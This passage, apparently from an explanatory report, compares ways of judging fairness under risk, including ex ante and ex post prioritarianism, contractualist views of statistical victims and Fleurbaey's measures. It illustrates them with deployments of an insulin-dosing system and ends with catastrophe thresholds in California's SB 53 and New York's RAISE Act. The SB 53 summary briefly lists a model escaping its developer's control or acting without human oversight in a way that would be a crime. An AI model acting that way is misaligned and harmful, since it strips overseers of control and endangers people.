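The last row shows how many extra deaths this form of equality can allow. B is as bad as an equal risk of 1.99% for everybody, so the formula rates a 1.9% risk for all 1,000 patients, with 19 expected deaths, as better than the deaths of ten known patients. With a flatter $g$, fewer extra deaths would be acceptable.

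The ranking also depends on the assumption of equal starting points. If the kidney patients in D have a well-being of 0.5 when alive, and the others have 1, the square-root formula gives 980.4 for A and 981.6 for D. D now ranks higher because the formula counts the death of someone with a hard life as a smaller loss, so a rule meant to favor the badly off leads to placing a deadly risk on them. With a logarithmic $g$, which gives stronger priority to the badly off, A ranks above D at any starting level.

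### After the coin has landed

A hospital that follows the ex ante formula can choose a plan and then have to abandon it. Before the toss, the hospital's coin scores 2 × √½ ≈ 1.41, compared with 1 for giving Ana the dose. If the coin lands heads, Ana now expects 1 and Ben 0, for a score of 1, while a second toss would score 1.41. A hospital that followed the formula at each step would keep tossing and never treat anyone.

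It can also recommend an option that is certain to turn out worse. Suppose the toss delays treatment, so that whoever recovers ends up at 0.6 instead of 1. The toss then scores 2 × √0.3 ≈ 1.10, which is still higher than the score of 1 for treating one person immediately. But however the coin lands, one person ends up at 0.6 and the other at 0, whereas immediate treatment would have left one at 1 and the other at 0. Fleurbaey and colleagues consider this violation of dominance more serious than the endless tossing, for which economists have proposed a repair.

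One way to deal with both problems is to record the chances people had. Bardier and colleagues propose a family of measures that multiplies the equally distributed equivalent of each outcome by a factor. The factor is 1 if everyone's expectations were equal beforehand and lower otherwise. In a logarithmic version, giving Ana the dose outright has a factor of √(2 × 1)/1.5 ≈ 0.94 (the measure adds 1 to each person's expectation). The coin toss has a factor of 1 and keeps it after landing heads, because Ben had an equal chance, so a second toss would add nothing. The hospital would give up at most about 6% of the benefit to make the choice fair, compared with nearly half under the square-root formula.

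However, someone has to decide how far back the record of chances goes. Ben may have lost three earlier draws for other treatments, or may have been more likely from birth to get the disease. A measure that counts only the latest toss leaves out most of the unfairness in Ben's life, but no hospital has the data to count everything.

### The cost of random assignment

Risk measures from finance treat lotteries differently. In November 2026, Blier-Wong and colleagues studied a regulator who must assign two losses to two institutions, one each, and flips a fair coin to decide which institution takes which loss.

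Suppose one loss is certain to be 0 and the other is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 million dollars. Over the worst half of cases, the expected shortfalls of the two losses are 0 and (⅓ × 2 + ⅙ × 1)/½ ≈ 1.67. If the regulator assigns one loss to each institution, the institutions' expected shortfalls add up to 1.67. If a fair coin decides which institution bears which loss, each institution loses 2 with probability ⅙, 1 with probability ⅙ and otherwise 0. Each then has an expected shortfall of 1, so the sum rises to 2 even though the combined loss is the same in every state.

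Blier-Wong and colleagues call the extra 0.33 the fairness premium. It is never negative for a law-invariant measure that is concave in probabilistic mixtures, meaning that a random choice between two losses is at least as risky as the average of their separate risks. Expected shortfall and the entropic risk measure have this property, but value at risk does not. If one institution is certain to lose 0 and the other is certain to lose 1, their values at risk at the 50% level add up to 1. If a coin toss decides which institution bears which loss, the sum falls to 0 because each has an even chance of losing nothing, although one of them will still lose 1.

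Side payments can remove the premium. In the example, the institutions agree before the toss that whoever draws the safe loss will pay the other half a million dollars. Each one's expected shortfall falls to 0.83, and the sum is back to 1.67. Blier-Wong and colleagues make this possibility an axiom, Fair-Coin Compensation. For any losses $X$ and $Y$ and an independent fair coin $B$ that equals 1 or 0,

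$$\inf_a\, \rho\big(B(X+a) + (1-B)(Y-a)\big) = \frac{\rho(X)+\rho(Y)}{2}.$$

The optimized certainty equivalents are exactly the measures that satisfy this axiom and two standard ones, aversion to spread and the rule that a certain loss has a risk equal to its size. They generalize the reserve formula for expected shortfall by allowing other convex penalties on the loss that the reserve does not cover. Value at risk fails the axiom, and so does the average of two expected shortfalls at different levels. In the example, expected shortfall requires a payment of 0.5 over the worst half and 1 over the worst quarter, so no single payment removes the premium for their average.

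The result concerns money, and a patient who dies cannot use a side payment, although the patient's family could. Suppose the health service computes each insulin patient's own expected shortfall over the worst 5% of cases and adds up the results. For B, the sum is 10. If a lottery picks the ten victims instead, each patient has a 1% risk and an expected shortfall of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the sum is 200. D scores 50, and A and C also score 200. This reverses the ex ante prioritarian ranking. The sum would be useful to a service that had to hold a separate compensation reserve for each patient, because uncertainty about who will die makes separate reserves expensive. But using it to judge fairness would penalize B's lottery for giving everyone the same chance.

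### Identified and statistical victims

Ex ante prioritarianism still lets many small gains outweigh one large loss. Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, does not allow this. It holds that an act is right if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it. It considers each person's objection separately instead of adding objections up, so one death outweighs any number of headaches. A contractualist therefore has to decide whether someone exposed to a tiny risk of death objects to the risk or to the death.

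Johann Frick argued in 2015 for counting the risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless a government makes one of three vaccines. The table uses Rüger's scale, on which full health is 10, life with one paralyzed leg is 8 and death is 0, and measures each complaint as the loss from full health.

| Vaccine | Effect | Strongest complaint, counting risks | Strongest complaint, counting outcomes |
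|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralyzed leg | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Each child has an independent 0.1% risk of death | 0.01 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 children, whose names are known, die | 10 | 10 |

Ex ante contractualism, which evaluates options by the risks people face, selects vaccine 2. Ex post contractualism evaluates them by their outcomes and selects vaccine 1, because at least one child is virtually certain to die under vaccine 2, and that child's complaint outweighs the complaint of a child left with a paralyzed leg.

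Frick's argument for vaccine 2 starts with a single child, Ann. Someone choosing only for her sake would pick vaccine 2, since it gives her an expected well-being of 9.99 instead of 8. The same is true of every other child, so the government can tell each of them, including those who die, that it acted in their interest. Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues similarly that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that an act toward a group may be made up of many such acts. Scanlon originally defended the ex post view but changed his position and credited Frick.

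A hospital might try to exploit the ex ante view by drawing lots for the ten old sensors in deployment B, so that everyone starts with a 1% risk. Frick's decomposition test rules this out. As Zameska (2025) describes it in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, the test applies to how risks fall at the moment of choice, whatever draws came before. Once the lots are drawn, switching on the system would kill ten known people, who each have a full complaint.

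The ex ante view struggles to account for the number of people harmed. If only the strongest complaint counts, the health service should reject D, with its 20% risk for 50 kidney patients, in favor of a system that spares them and exposes the other 950 patients to a 19% risk. That would raise expected deaths from 10 to about 180. In a starker case from Francis, a rescuer can save either one Californian, Ted, or the 800 people whom a lottery will select to die from among eight million New Yorkers. Each New Yorker's risk is one in ten thousand, so the ex ante view favors saving Ted. Frick answers that complaints are only part of morality, and that concern for people's well-being can outweigh Ted's complaint. Francis replies that this concern must let deaths add up without letting many headaches outweigh a death, and that a theory able to do this would no longer need Frick's complaints.

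In public health, the conflict between saving the greater number and saving the people most at risk is known as Geoffrey Rose's prevention paradox. John (2014) argues in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that ex ante contractualism matches common intuitions in many of these cases but might never match all our intuitions about risk.

Otsuka (2015), in *Risking Life and Limb*, holds instead that a statistical victim's complaint is as strong as an identified one's. A complaint should be discounted for the chance that nobody will suffer the harm, not for each person's own chance of escaping it. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend a related view in *Decide As You Would with Full Information!* Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells three of Otsuka's cases. In each, a government must release a hazard either over Florida, where Bob Johnson will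 lose a leg, or over California, where each of 40 million people faces a one-in-40-million risk of death.

- In Dust, the hazard will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition, and nobody knows who that is.
- In Wheel, a random device will pick one Californian to die.
- In Guns, each Californian faces a separate random risk. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them dies, and one death is expected on average.

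If we measure complaints by each named person's risk, Bob Johnson has by far the strongest complaint in all three cases. Otsuka would sacrifice the leg in Dust and Wheel because somebody is certain to die. Otsuka also thinks that uncertainty about the number of victims in a case like Guns gives no reason to favor an identified person. Steuwer distinguishes Dust from Wheel because the victim in Dust already exists as a particular person with a 100% risk, and so has a full complaint even though nobody can name them. In Wheel, no such person exists before the device runs.

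Zameska compares taking a one-in-six chance of shooting a person in plain view with destroying an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. Zameska argues that an ex post contractualist should destroy the box rather than risk the shooting, because we owe justification to actual people and the box may be empty. The argument relies on Scanlon's idea of morality as a relationship between persons. Someone who cares only about preventing deaths has no reason to accept it, because both acts are equally likely to kill.

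### Risk depends on what the assessor knows

Rüger's main objection to Frick concerns information. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and has a bystander choose which boxes he shoots at. One option is the single box made of ordinary glass, which would kill Zeta, the hostage inside. The other is the remaining 25 boxes, whose thick glass would stop the bullets, but the hostages inside would be left disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. A contractualist would spare Zeta. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque, so that any hostage might be in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the ex ante view favors killing whoever is in the weak box. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes opaque should make killing someone acceptable. A defender of Frick can answer that all 26 hostages,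 including Zeta, would now vote for shooting at the weak box. The two sides disagree about whether a preference deserves respect when it depends on not knowing one's own position.

The same issue arises for the insulin system. Suppose deployment A's errors kill the ten patients who have a rare enzyme that nobody has tested for, rather than killing patients at random. Before a test, everyone's risk is 1% and the ex ante prioritarian score is 995.0. After it, ten patients have a risk of 100% and the score is 990, although the test has not changed who will die. A service that wants a good score therefore has an incentive not to test. Frick's theory limits this incentive, because under it ignorance is an excuse only when finding out would cost more than anyone could reasonably expect the service to spend. Testing would also let the service identify the ten patients and take them off the system,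 a benefit that the score does not include.

Even without a new test, a person's risk depends on the reference class, the group whose record the assessor uses to estimate it. A 75-year-old kidney patient in D has a 1% risk as one of the 1,000 patients and a 20% risk as one of the 50 with kidney disease. If 20 of those 50 are over 70 and have an average risk of 35%, while the other 30 average 10%, this patient's risk becomes 35%. These finer classes lower D's score from 994.7 to 994.6. As with fairness measures for groups, two assessors who draw the classes differently can honestly report different levels of unfairness for the same system. With perfect prediction, everyone's expected well-being is either 0 or 1, and the score is the number of survivors. All four deployments would then average 990, and the criterion would rank them equally.

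Steuwer responds by using objective chances, which depend on the state of the world and not on what anyone knows. The ten patients with the enzyme then have full complaints before any test, so ignorance no longer makes a policy easier to justify. But an assessor cannot calculate chances that depend on unknown facts. If a system's errors follow entirely from facts about its patients, almost every victim counts as certain to be harmed from the start, and the ex ante view differs little from the ex post one. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, also thinks that the ex ante view gives too much weight to irrelevant information about identity, and proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

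*Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2023) traces how insurers' idea of fairness changed as their predictions improved. When industrial accidents multiplied in the late 19th century, nobody could foresee which workers would be hurt, so equal contributions to a common pool seemed fair. François Ewald, a historian of the welfare state, wrote that "strictly speaking there is no such thing as an individual risk", because risk becomes calculable only across a population. Private insurers later adopted actuarial fairness, under which each customer pays their own expected loss, though in practice they long charged people the average for their group. From the 1980s, anti-discrimination law restricted some of these groupings, and insurers turned toward data on individual behavior, such as driving records from devices in cars. Taken to the limit, this would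 create "groups of one", with each customer priced separately.

If each insulin patient bought $100,000 of cover against death from a dosing error, the actuarially fair premium in A would be $1,000 for everyone. In D the kidney patients would pay $20,000 and the rest nothing. In B the ten sensor wearers would pay the full $100,000, so insurance would be worthless to them. As prediction improves, premiums move from those in A toward those in B, even if the same people die. Fröhlich and Williamson contrast actuarial fairness with solidarity, under which people with different risks contribute equally. Solidarity would keep the premium at $1,000 in all four deployments, so kidney patients would not pay more once their higher risk could be predicted. It would spread the financial cost of the deaths, but the ten sensor wearers in B would still die.

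## Inequality in what finally happens

Sharing the cost of dosing errors through insurance does not change who dies. Under the ex post approach, fairness depends on those final results, assessed one column of the loss table at a time.

### Ex post prioritarianism

The prioritarian version applies the concave function $g$ to each person's final well-being, adds up the results in each state, and takes the expected value:

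$$W = \sum_s \pi_s \sum_i g(u_{is}),$$

where $\pi_s$ is the probability of state $s$ and $u_{is}$ is person $i$'s well-being in that state. Under this formula, a fair chance has no value of its own. Diamond's coin toss scores 1, the same as giving Ana the dose outright, because either way one person ends up at 1 and the other at 0.

A formula that penalizes unequal outcomes might be expected to distinguish between the four deployments of the insulin system, but it does not. Suppose again that every patient has a well-being of 1 if they survive and 0 if they die. A patient with a risk $p_i$ of death contributes $(1-p_i)\,g(1) + p_i\,g(0)$, so the total is

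$$W = 1000\,g(1) - [g(1) - g(0)] \sum_i p_i.$$

The last sum is the expected number of deaths, which is ten in every deployment. With the square root as $g$, all four deployments score 990, and they would also tie under any other $g$.

The tie arises because the two sums in the formula can be taken in either order. $W$ is therefore the number of people multiplied by the average of $g$ over the pooled distribution of well-being, which doesn't show who has each level of well-being or in which state. The shape of $g$ still affects how harms of different severity compare. With the square root, a death counts as a loss of 1, while two injuries that each reduce well-being by half a unit count as 0.59 together. But the score is the same whether the ten expected deaths are those of ten known patients or all come from a 1% chance of killing everyone.

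D scores differently from the others only if its 50 kidney patients were worse off to begin with. If their well-being when alive is 0.5, A scores 975.5 and D scores 978.3, so D ranks higher, as it did under the ex ante formula with the square root. A logarithmic $g$ reversed the ranking under that formula, but no increasing $g$ with a finite value at zero can reverse it here, because $g(0.5) - g(0)$ is always smaller than $g(1) - g(0)$.

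The kidney patients do get priority if the harm is an injury that lowers every victim's well-being by 0.4. The weighted loss is then 3.9 in D and 2.3 in A, so A ranks higher. They can also get priority when the harm is death, if $u$ covers a person's whole life and not just the years ahead. Suppose kidney patients have a lifetime total of 20 if they die now and 30 if they survive, while the other patients have 40 if they die now and 50 if they survive. With the square root, a kidney patient's death then counts for 1.01 and another patient's for 0.75. An assessor therefore has to decide which period well-being covers before using the formula to compare deaths.

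### A gamble that everyone prefers

The ex post formula can also rank one option above another even when everybody prefers the second. In the table, Ana and Ben face three options, and $g$ is the square root.

| | Ana's expected well-being | Ben's expected well-being | Ex post prioritarian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 100 each or 0 each | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 36 each for certain | 36 | 36 | 12 |
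| 25 for Ana and 49 for Ben, for certain | 25 | 49 | 12 |

The gamble scores ½ × (10 + 10) + ½ × 0 = 10, and a guaranteed 36 each scores 6 + 6 = 12. The formula ranks the guaranteed option higher, although the gamble gives both people a better prospect. This violates ex ante Pareto. A concern for equality cannot justify the ranking, because Ana and Ben end up equally well off under both options.

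*A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism* (Ord, 2015) showed that the formula can even favor inequality. The third option gives Ana 25 and Ben 49 and scores 5 + 7 = 12, so it too ranks above the gamble. Yet it is certain to leave them unequal, has a lower expected total, and gives each of them a worse prospect. Ord's own example compares an even chance of 4 each or 100 each with a certain 36 for one person and 49 for the other. *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie, 2023) reproduces these numbers. A similar case exists for every strictly concave $g$.

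The problem is that the concavity of $g$ gives extra weight both to people who are worse off than others and to the worse of one person's possible futures. Since the numbers in the table already measure well-being, the second weighting adds caution that neither Ana nor Ben has any reason to share.

### The expected equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposed a way to remove the extra caution. First convert each outcome into its equally distributed equivalent, and then take the expected value of the results:

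$$W = \sum_s \pi_s\; g^{-1}\!\left(\frac1n \sum_i g(u_{is})\right).$$

When everyone is at the same level, $g^{-1}$ undoes $g$, so the gamble is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. Each of the certain options is worth 36, since its average square root is 6. The gamble now ranks first, which avoids Ord's counterexample.

Fleurbaey derived this measure from weak requirements. One is dominance, which rules out preferring an option that is certain to turn out worse. The others apply ex ante Pareto only where there is no risk, or where there is no inequality in any state. To compare two options, his argument replaces each outcome with one that gives everybody its equally distributed equivalent. By dominance, this makes neither option better or worse. Everyone now faces the same risk, so by the restricted Pareto principle the option with the higher expected level is better. With a continuity condition,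 these requirements fix the form of the measure, but not the degree of aversion to inequality.

The four deployments no longer tie. If $k$ of the 1,000 patients die, the equally distributed equivalent under the square root is $(1 - k/1000)^2$.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post prioritarian score | 990 | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | 0.980110 | 0.980100 | 0.990000 | 0.980108 |
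| Chance that nobody dies | 0.004% | 0 | 99% | 0.001% |

C, the faulty update that kills either everyone or no one, comes first by a wide margin. The full order is C, A, D, B, the reverse of the order by expected shortfall of total deaths. The first death lowers the equally distributed equivalent by about 0.002, because it leaves one person far below 999 others. The last death lowers it by only 0.000001, because almost everyone else is already dead. Since each further death lowers the equivalent by less, the measure ranks options higher when all the deaths fall in the same state. It even ranks a 1.9% chance of killing all 1,000 patients, with 19 expected deaths, above the certain death of ten.

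Fleurbaey accepts this kind of ranking. In one of his examples, a hazard gives each of two people a 50% risk of death. Preventing it is most urgent if exactly one of them will die, less urgent if their risks are independent, and least urgent if they will live or die together. He finds it intuitive that a hazard certain to kill is worse than one that may well spare everybody. He attributes the opposite intuition, that a shared catastrophe is especially bad, to a worry that it would endanger later generations. Those generations should already be in the table, so their losses would count separately.

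This explains why an assessor need not add a special penalty for catastrophe, but it does not justify accepting nine extra expected deaths in order to share the risk. Stronger aversion to inequality makes the problem worse. If only the worst-off person's level counts, the score is the chance that nobody dies. B then scores zero and ranks below even a 99% chance of killing all 1,000 patients.

### Why the conflict with ex ante Pareto remains

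Fleurbaey's measure follows unanimous preferences about risks that everyone shares, but it can still overrule other unanimous preferences. Adler and Sanchirico give an example with two equally well-off people. One policy raises the well-being of one person by 900 units, and each has an even chance of being that person. Another policy raises both by 400 for certain. Each person's expected gain from the first policy is 450, so both prefer it. But if they start from zero, the expected equally distributed equivalent, calculated with the square root, is 225 for the first policy and 400 for the second, so the measure ranks the second higher.

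They proved that any continuous rule that favors equality faces this conflict if it evaluates outcomes before averaging. Suppose a gamble gives Ana 1 and Ben 0, or the reverse, with equal probability. An egalitarian rule ranks a certain 0.5 for each above this gamble, because the total is the same but is shared equally. By continuity, the certain option still ranks higher if both amounts are slightly lower, say 0.49, as long as the reduction is small enough for the rule in question. But Ana and Ben each expect 0.5 from the gamble, so both would choose it.

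Compensation removes the conflict only if it can move well-being between people and between states without loss. Suppose two states are equally likely. Ana will have 150 units of well-being in the first and 250 in the second, while Ben will have 200 and 100. A fund could take 25 units from whoever is better off in each state and give 24 to the other. An ex post planner may think the greater equality is worth the lost unit. But Ana and Ben would each lose 25 units in one state and gain 24 in the other, so each expects to lose half a unit, and an ex ante planner would reject the fund.

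Private insurance does not necessarily reduce inequality in final outcomes either. People who maximize their expected well-being buy insurance that pays out when money does them the most good, which may be when they are already doing well. Fleurbaey gives the example of people who enjoy consumption more when they are healthy. They would sign contracts that leave them with less to spend when they fall ill, which makes the final outcome more unequal.

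### Defenses of overruling everyone

Adler and Sanchirico accept the violation of ex ante Pareto. In their view, people who unanimously prefer a gamble are each considering only their own well-being, while an impartial planner also has to consider how well-being is distributed. It is unsurprising that these judgments can conflict, and the conflict does not show that the planner is wrong. They also reject an appeal to democracy, because people may vote on grounds other than self-interest, so a unanimous vote is not the same as an improvement in everyone's expected well-being.

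Fleurbaey's defense is that people's preferences before a risk is resolved are uninformed. Suppose Ana and Ben can either have 2 each for certain or toss a coin, with the winner getting 4 and the loser 0. Each is indifferent beforehand, but only because neither knows who will win. The planner knows that one will end up with 4 and the other with 0, and an impartial planner doesn't need to know which. A planner who forbids the toss overrules two uninformed preferences in favor of the informed preference that the loser will have. Welfare economists generally give informed preferences precedence.

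Neither defense applies when everyone shares the same fate. If Ana and Ben will both have 100 or both have 0, there is no inequality and no future loser whose interests conflict with a winner's. Adler and Sanchirico discuss this objection, starting with a society of one person. They suggest that a committed prioritarian may regard the planner's extra caution as justified paternalism. Anyone who finds that hard to accept can use rank-weighted functions, which give the largest weight to the lowest level of well-being, a smaller weight to the next lowest, and so on. When everyone has the same level, such a function reduces to that level, so it adds no caution about shared risks.

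Fleurbaey recommends a family of rank-weighted measures for a related reason. These measures follow people's expected well-being whenever the risk does not change anyone's rank, so people may take whatever risks they like within that limit. With weights of ⅔ for the worse-off person and ⅓ for the better-off one, the gamble for 100 each is worth 50, and the certain 25 and 49 are worth 33.

The prioritarians Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug also replied to Ord directly in 2019, arguing that prioritarians attach no importance to inequality as such, so his case should trouble them no more than any other violation of ex ante Pareto. Alexandrie objects that a utilitarian could dismiss every objection about distribution in the same way, by saying that distribution has no importance in itself. Ord points out that many people became prioritarians because they wanted more equal outcomes without approving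 of levelling down. For them, a formula that sometimes favours inequality to everyone's detriment defeats the purpose.

Alexandrie recommends that such prioritarians adopt Fleurbaey's measure. Ranking certain outcomes by the sum of $g(u_i)$ does not settle how to rank gambles, because society can maximize the expected value of any increasing function of that sum and still satisfy expected utility. Ex post prioritarianism takes the expected value of the sum itself, while Fleurbaey's measure applies $g^{-1}$ to the average of $g(u_i)$ before taking the expected value. Both rank certain outcomes identically, so both count as prioritarian on the usual definition, though not on a stricter one proposed by McCarthy.

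### People whom the choice does not affect

The main argument for using the plain sum concerns people whom a decision does not affect. Adler and colleagues gave the first complete set of axioms for ex post prioritarianism in 2025. They proved that it is the only approach satisfying all five of these:

- With no risk, an option is better if somebody gains and nobody loses.
- Small changes in well-being do not cause jumps in the ranking.
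- Society ranks options by the expected value of some function of the outcome.
- With no risk, the ranking satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle about transfers to worse-off people.
- The ranking of two options does not depend on the well-being of people who face exactly the same prospect under both.

The fifth axiom, called prospect independence of the unconcerned, rules out Fleurbaey's measure. When outcomes are certain, it requires society to add up a separate term for each person. The third axiom still allows society to apply a further function, such as Fleurbaey's inverse, to that sum before averaging across states. When applied to risky options, the fifth axiom requires this function to be a straight line, so it does not change the ranking. Equal treatment of persons is not listed as an axiom because it follows from the others.

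Adler and colleagues defend the fifth axiom by considering the dead. A full table of well-being would include everyone who has ever lived. If archaeologists discovered that illness had made Cleopatra's life miserable, it would be strange for that to change a public policy today.

Suppose Ana is the only living person, and the only other person in the table is a dead ancestor. Ana has to choose between a certain 36 and an even chance of 100 or 0. Under Fleurbaey's measure with the square root, which option is better depends on how well the ancestor lived.

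| | Ancestor's well-being was 25 | Ancestor's well-being was 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana takes a certain 36 | 30.25 | 49 |
| Ana takes an even chance of 100 or 0 | 31.25 | 48.5 |

Fleurbaey calls this a serious challenge. He considers the modest requirement that a group whose members all share the same risk should be free to go by its own expected well-being when everyone else's situation is certain. He proves that this requirement and dominance together lead back to a weighted sum of expected well-being, which leaves no room for aversion to inequality. He replies that comparisons with the past are less strange than they look. The rank-weighted measures restrict a generation's risks only when bad luck could leave it worse off than its ancestors, which resembles the idea of sustainability. An assessor could instead leave past generations out. The evaluation would then depend on when it is made,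 but Fleurbaey expects few practical inconsistencies, since hardly any decision leaves the present generation unaffected.

Unaffected people who are alive raise the same difficulty. Suppose the 1,000 insulin patients live in a country of one million, where everyone else is at 1. In the table for the patients alone, C's shortfall from a perfect score was about half of B's. For the whole country, C's shortfall is only 0.05% smaller than B's. As the unaffected population grows, Fleurbaey's measure ranks options more like the ex post prioritarian sum does, so the four deployments almost tie again. His measure makes a large difference only for risks that threaten most of the people in the table, and the assessor has to decide whom to include.

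Adler and colleagues also show that the two approaches cannot be reconciled, because the fifth axiom conflicts with two other conditions. The first is that when everyone shares the same risk, only expected well-being matters. The second is that if two options have the same total well-being in every state, one that always divides it equally is better than one that does not. Suppose Ana and Ben each have an even chance of a well-being of 2 or 0. If they win or lose together, the first condition makes this as good as a certain 1 each. If one wins exactly when the other loses, the second condition makes it worse than a certain 1 each. Sharing the same outcome is therefore better, which violates the fifth axiom.

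Suppose Ana wins on heads. Moving Ben's win from heads to tails makes things worse, because they no longer win together. By the fifth axiom, the same move must make things worse whatever Ana's prospect is. But if Ana wins on tails, the move makes things better, because they now win together, so the three conditions cannot all hold.

The move does not change either person's own chances, so Adler and colleagues think society should be indifferent to it. Ex post prioritarianism is indifferent to it, unlike Fleurbaey's measure. They conclude that his measure respects individual prospects less than its treatment of shared risks suggests. A defender of the measure can answer that whether people share a fate is a feature of the outcome, even though it isn't part of anyone's individual prospect.

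### Combining fair chances with fair outcomes

None of the ex post measures above counts a lottery's fairness as a benefit, unless the assessor has already adjusted the well-being numbers to include it. Several economists have proposed the simplest remedy, which is to average an ex ante score and an ex post score. Fleurbaey and colleagues object that such mixtures usually have the faults of both.

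Two examples with the square root and equal weights show this. Suppose the coin toss for the single dose again delays treatment, this time leaving the winner at 0.9 instead of 1. The toss scores 1.34 ex ante and 0.95 ex post, for an average of 1.15. Treating Ana immediately scores 1 on both, so the mixture ranks the toss higher even though its outcome is certain to be worse. The mixture also violates ex ante Pareto, since it ranks a certain 40 each (12.6) above an even chance of 100 each or 0 each (12.1).

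Fleurbaey and colleagues instead include people's earlier chances in the evaluation of each outcome. They replace a person's final well-being with a blend of what that person got and what they could have expected. One version of their formula simplifies to an expected geometric mean:

$$W = \sum_s \pi_s \left(\prod_i \big(\lambda u_{is} + (1-\lambda)E[u_i] + \gamma\big)\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on final outcomes, and the constant $\gamma$ keeps every term positive. If $\lambda$ is ½ and $\gamma$ is 1, giving Ana the dose outright scores 0.414, tossing a coin for it scores 0.479, and an even chance that both recover or neither does scores 0.5. These scores are the formula's results minus 1, which returns them to the original scale. The formula therefore ranks the fair lottery above giving Ana the dose outright, and still ranks a shared fate above an unequal one.

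For the insulin system, C, the shared catastrophe, scores highest at 0.9900, followed by A at 0.9893, D at 0.9888 and B at 0.9862. The order is the same as under Fleurbaey's earlier measure, but the gap between A and B is about 300 times larger because the formula counts the hopeless prospects of B's ten victims as well as their deaths.

It also has drawbacks. The presence of unaffected people can change how it ranks a risk that a group shares equally. It works only when every blended level is above $-\gamma$, so a single life that is bad enough would make it unusable. The assessor also has to choose $\lambda$, which sets how far a fair chance can make up for a bad result. Fleurbaey and colleagues present the measure as an illustration and conclude that their axioms did not yield a fully satisfactory one.

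### What each view gives up

The table sets the main approaches against four requirements, each of which has some appeal on its own.

| | Never favors an option certain to turn out worse | Follows expected well-being when everyone shares the same risk | Ignores unaffected people | Prefers equal outcomes when totals are the same in every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
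| Ex ante prioritarianism | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ex post prioritarianism | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the utilitarian sum and ex ante prioritarianism fully satisfy ex ante Pareto. Sufficientarian views that apply their threshold to final outcomes depart from it even further. If the threshold is 5, the version that Adler and colleagues study ranks giving everyone 5 for sure above a prospect that gives everyone 100 but has a one-in-a-million chance of giving everyone 4.9.

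Any measure that satisfies all five of Adler and colleagues' axioms must rank deployments A, B, C and D equally when the patients start out equally well off. If the health service thinks killing ten named patients is worse than exposing everyone to a 1% risk of death, it has to reject at least one axiom. Ex ante prioritarians reject expected utility for society. Fleurbaey rejects independence from unaffected people, and has to accept that a small chance of killing all 1,000 patients can be better than either the ten named deaths or the 1% risk to everyone.

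## Casualty and damage thresholds in AI law and safety frameworks

A government worried about large accidents can require special care with any risk above a certain size, without having to rank a small chance of a thousand deaths against ten certain ones. California, New York and Illinois have done this for the most advanced AI models. All three set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident.

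### California's definition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). SB 53 covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

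The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by several conditions, all of which have to hold:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- The developer's work on the model, or its use or release, would materially contribute to the harm. It need not be the only cause.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
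- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

For an incident of a listed kind, let $N$ be the number of people killed or seriously injured and $P$ the property loss in dollars. The threshold reduces the incident to a yes or a no:

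$$T = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N > 50 \text{ or } P > 10^9,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Like value at risk, $T$ ignores how far a loss exceeds the threshold, so 51 serious injuries give the same result as 51 million deaths. Exactly 50 deaths and exactly $1 billion of damage together give 0, because neither figure exceeds its limit. Having separate limits does, however, let the state avoid assigning a monetary value to a death.

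Legislators lowered the threshold during drafting. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a draft with a threshold of more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives more than 50. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly also used 100. SB 53 requires a state department to review several of the law's definitions every year, including that of a frontier model, but not that of catastrophic risk.

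The definition determines which risks a large developer must assess, describe to the public and report to the state. Crossing the threshold does not make a model illegal. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of their own frameworks.

### New York, Illinois and the developers

The definition now in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), matches California's almost word for word. The governor reportedly threatened to replace the entire bill with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and the compromise adopted much of California's text. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education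 (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the 2025 article. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

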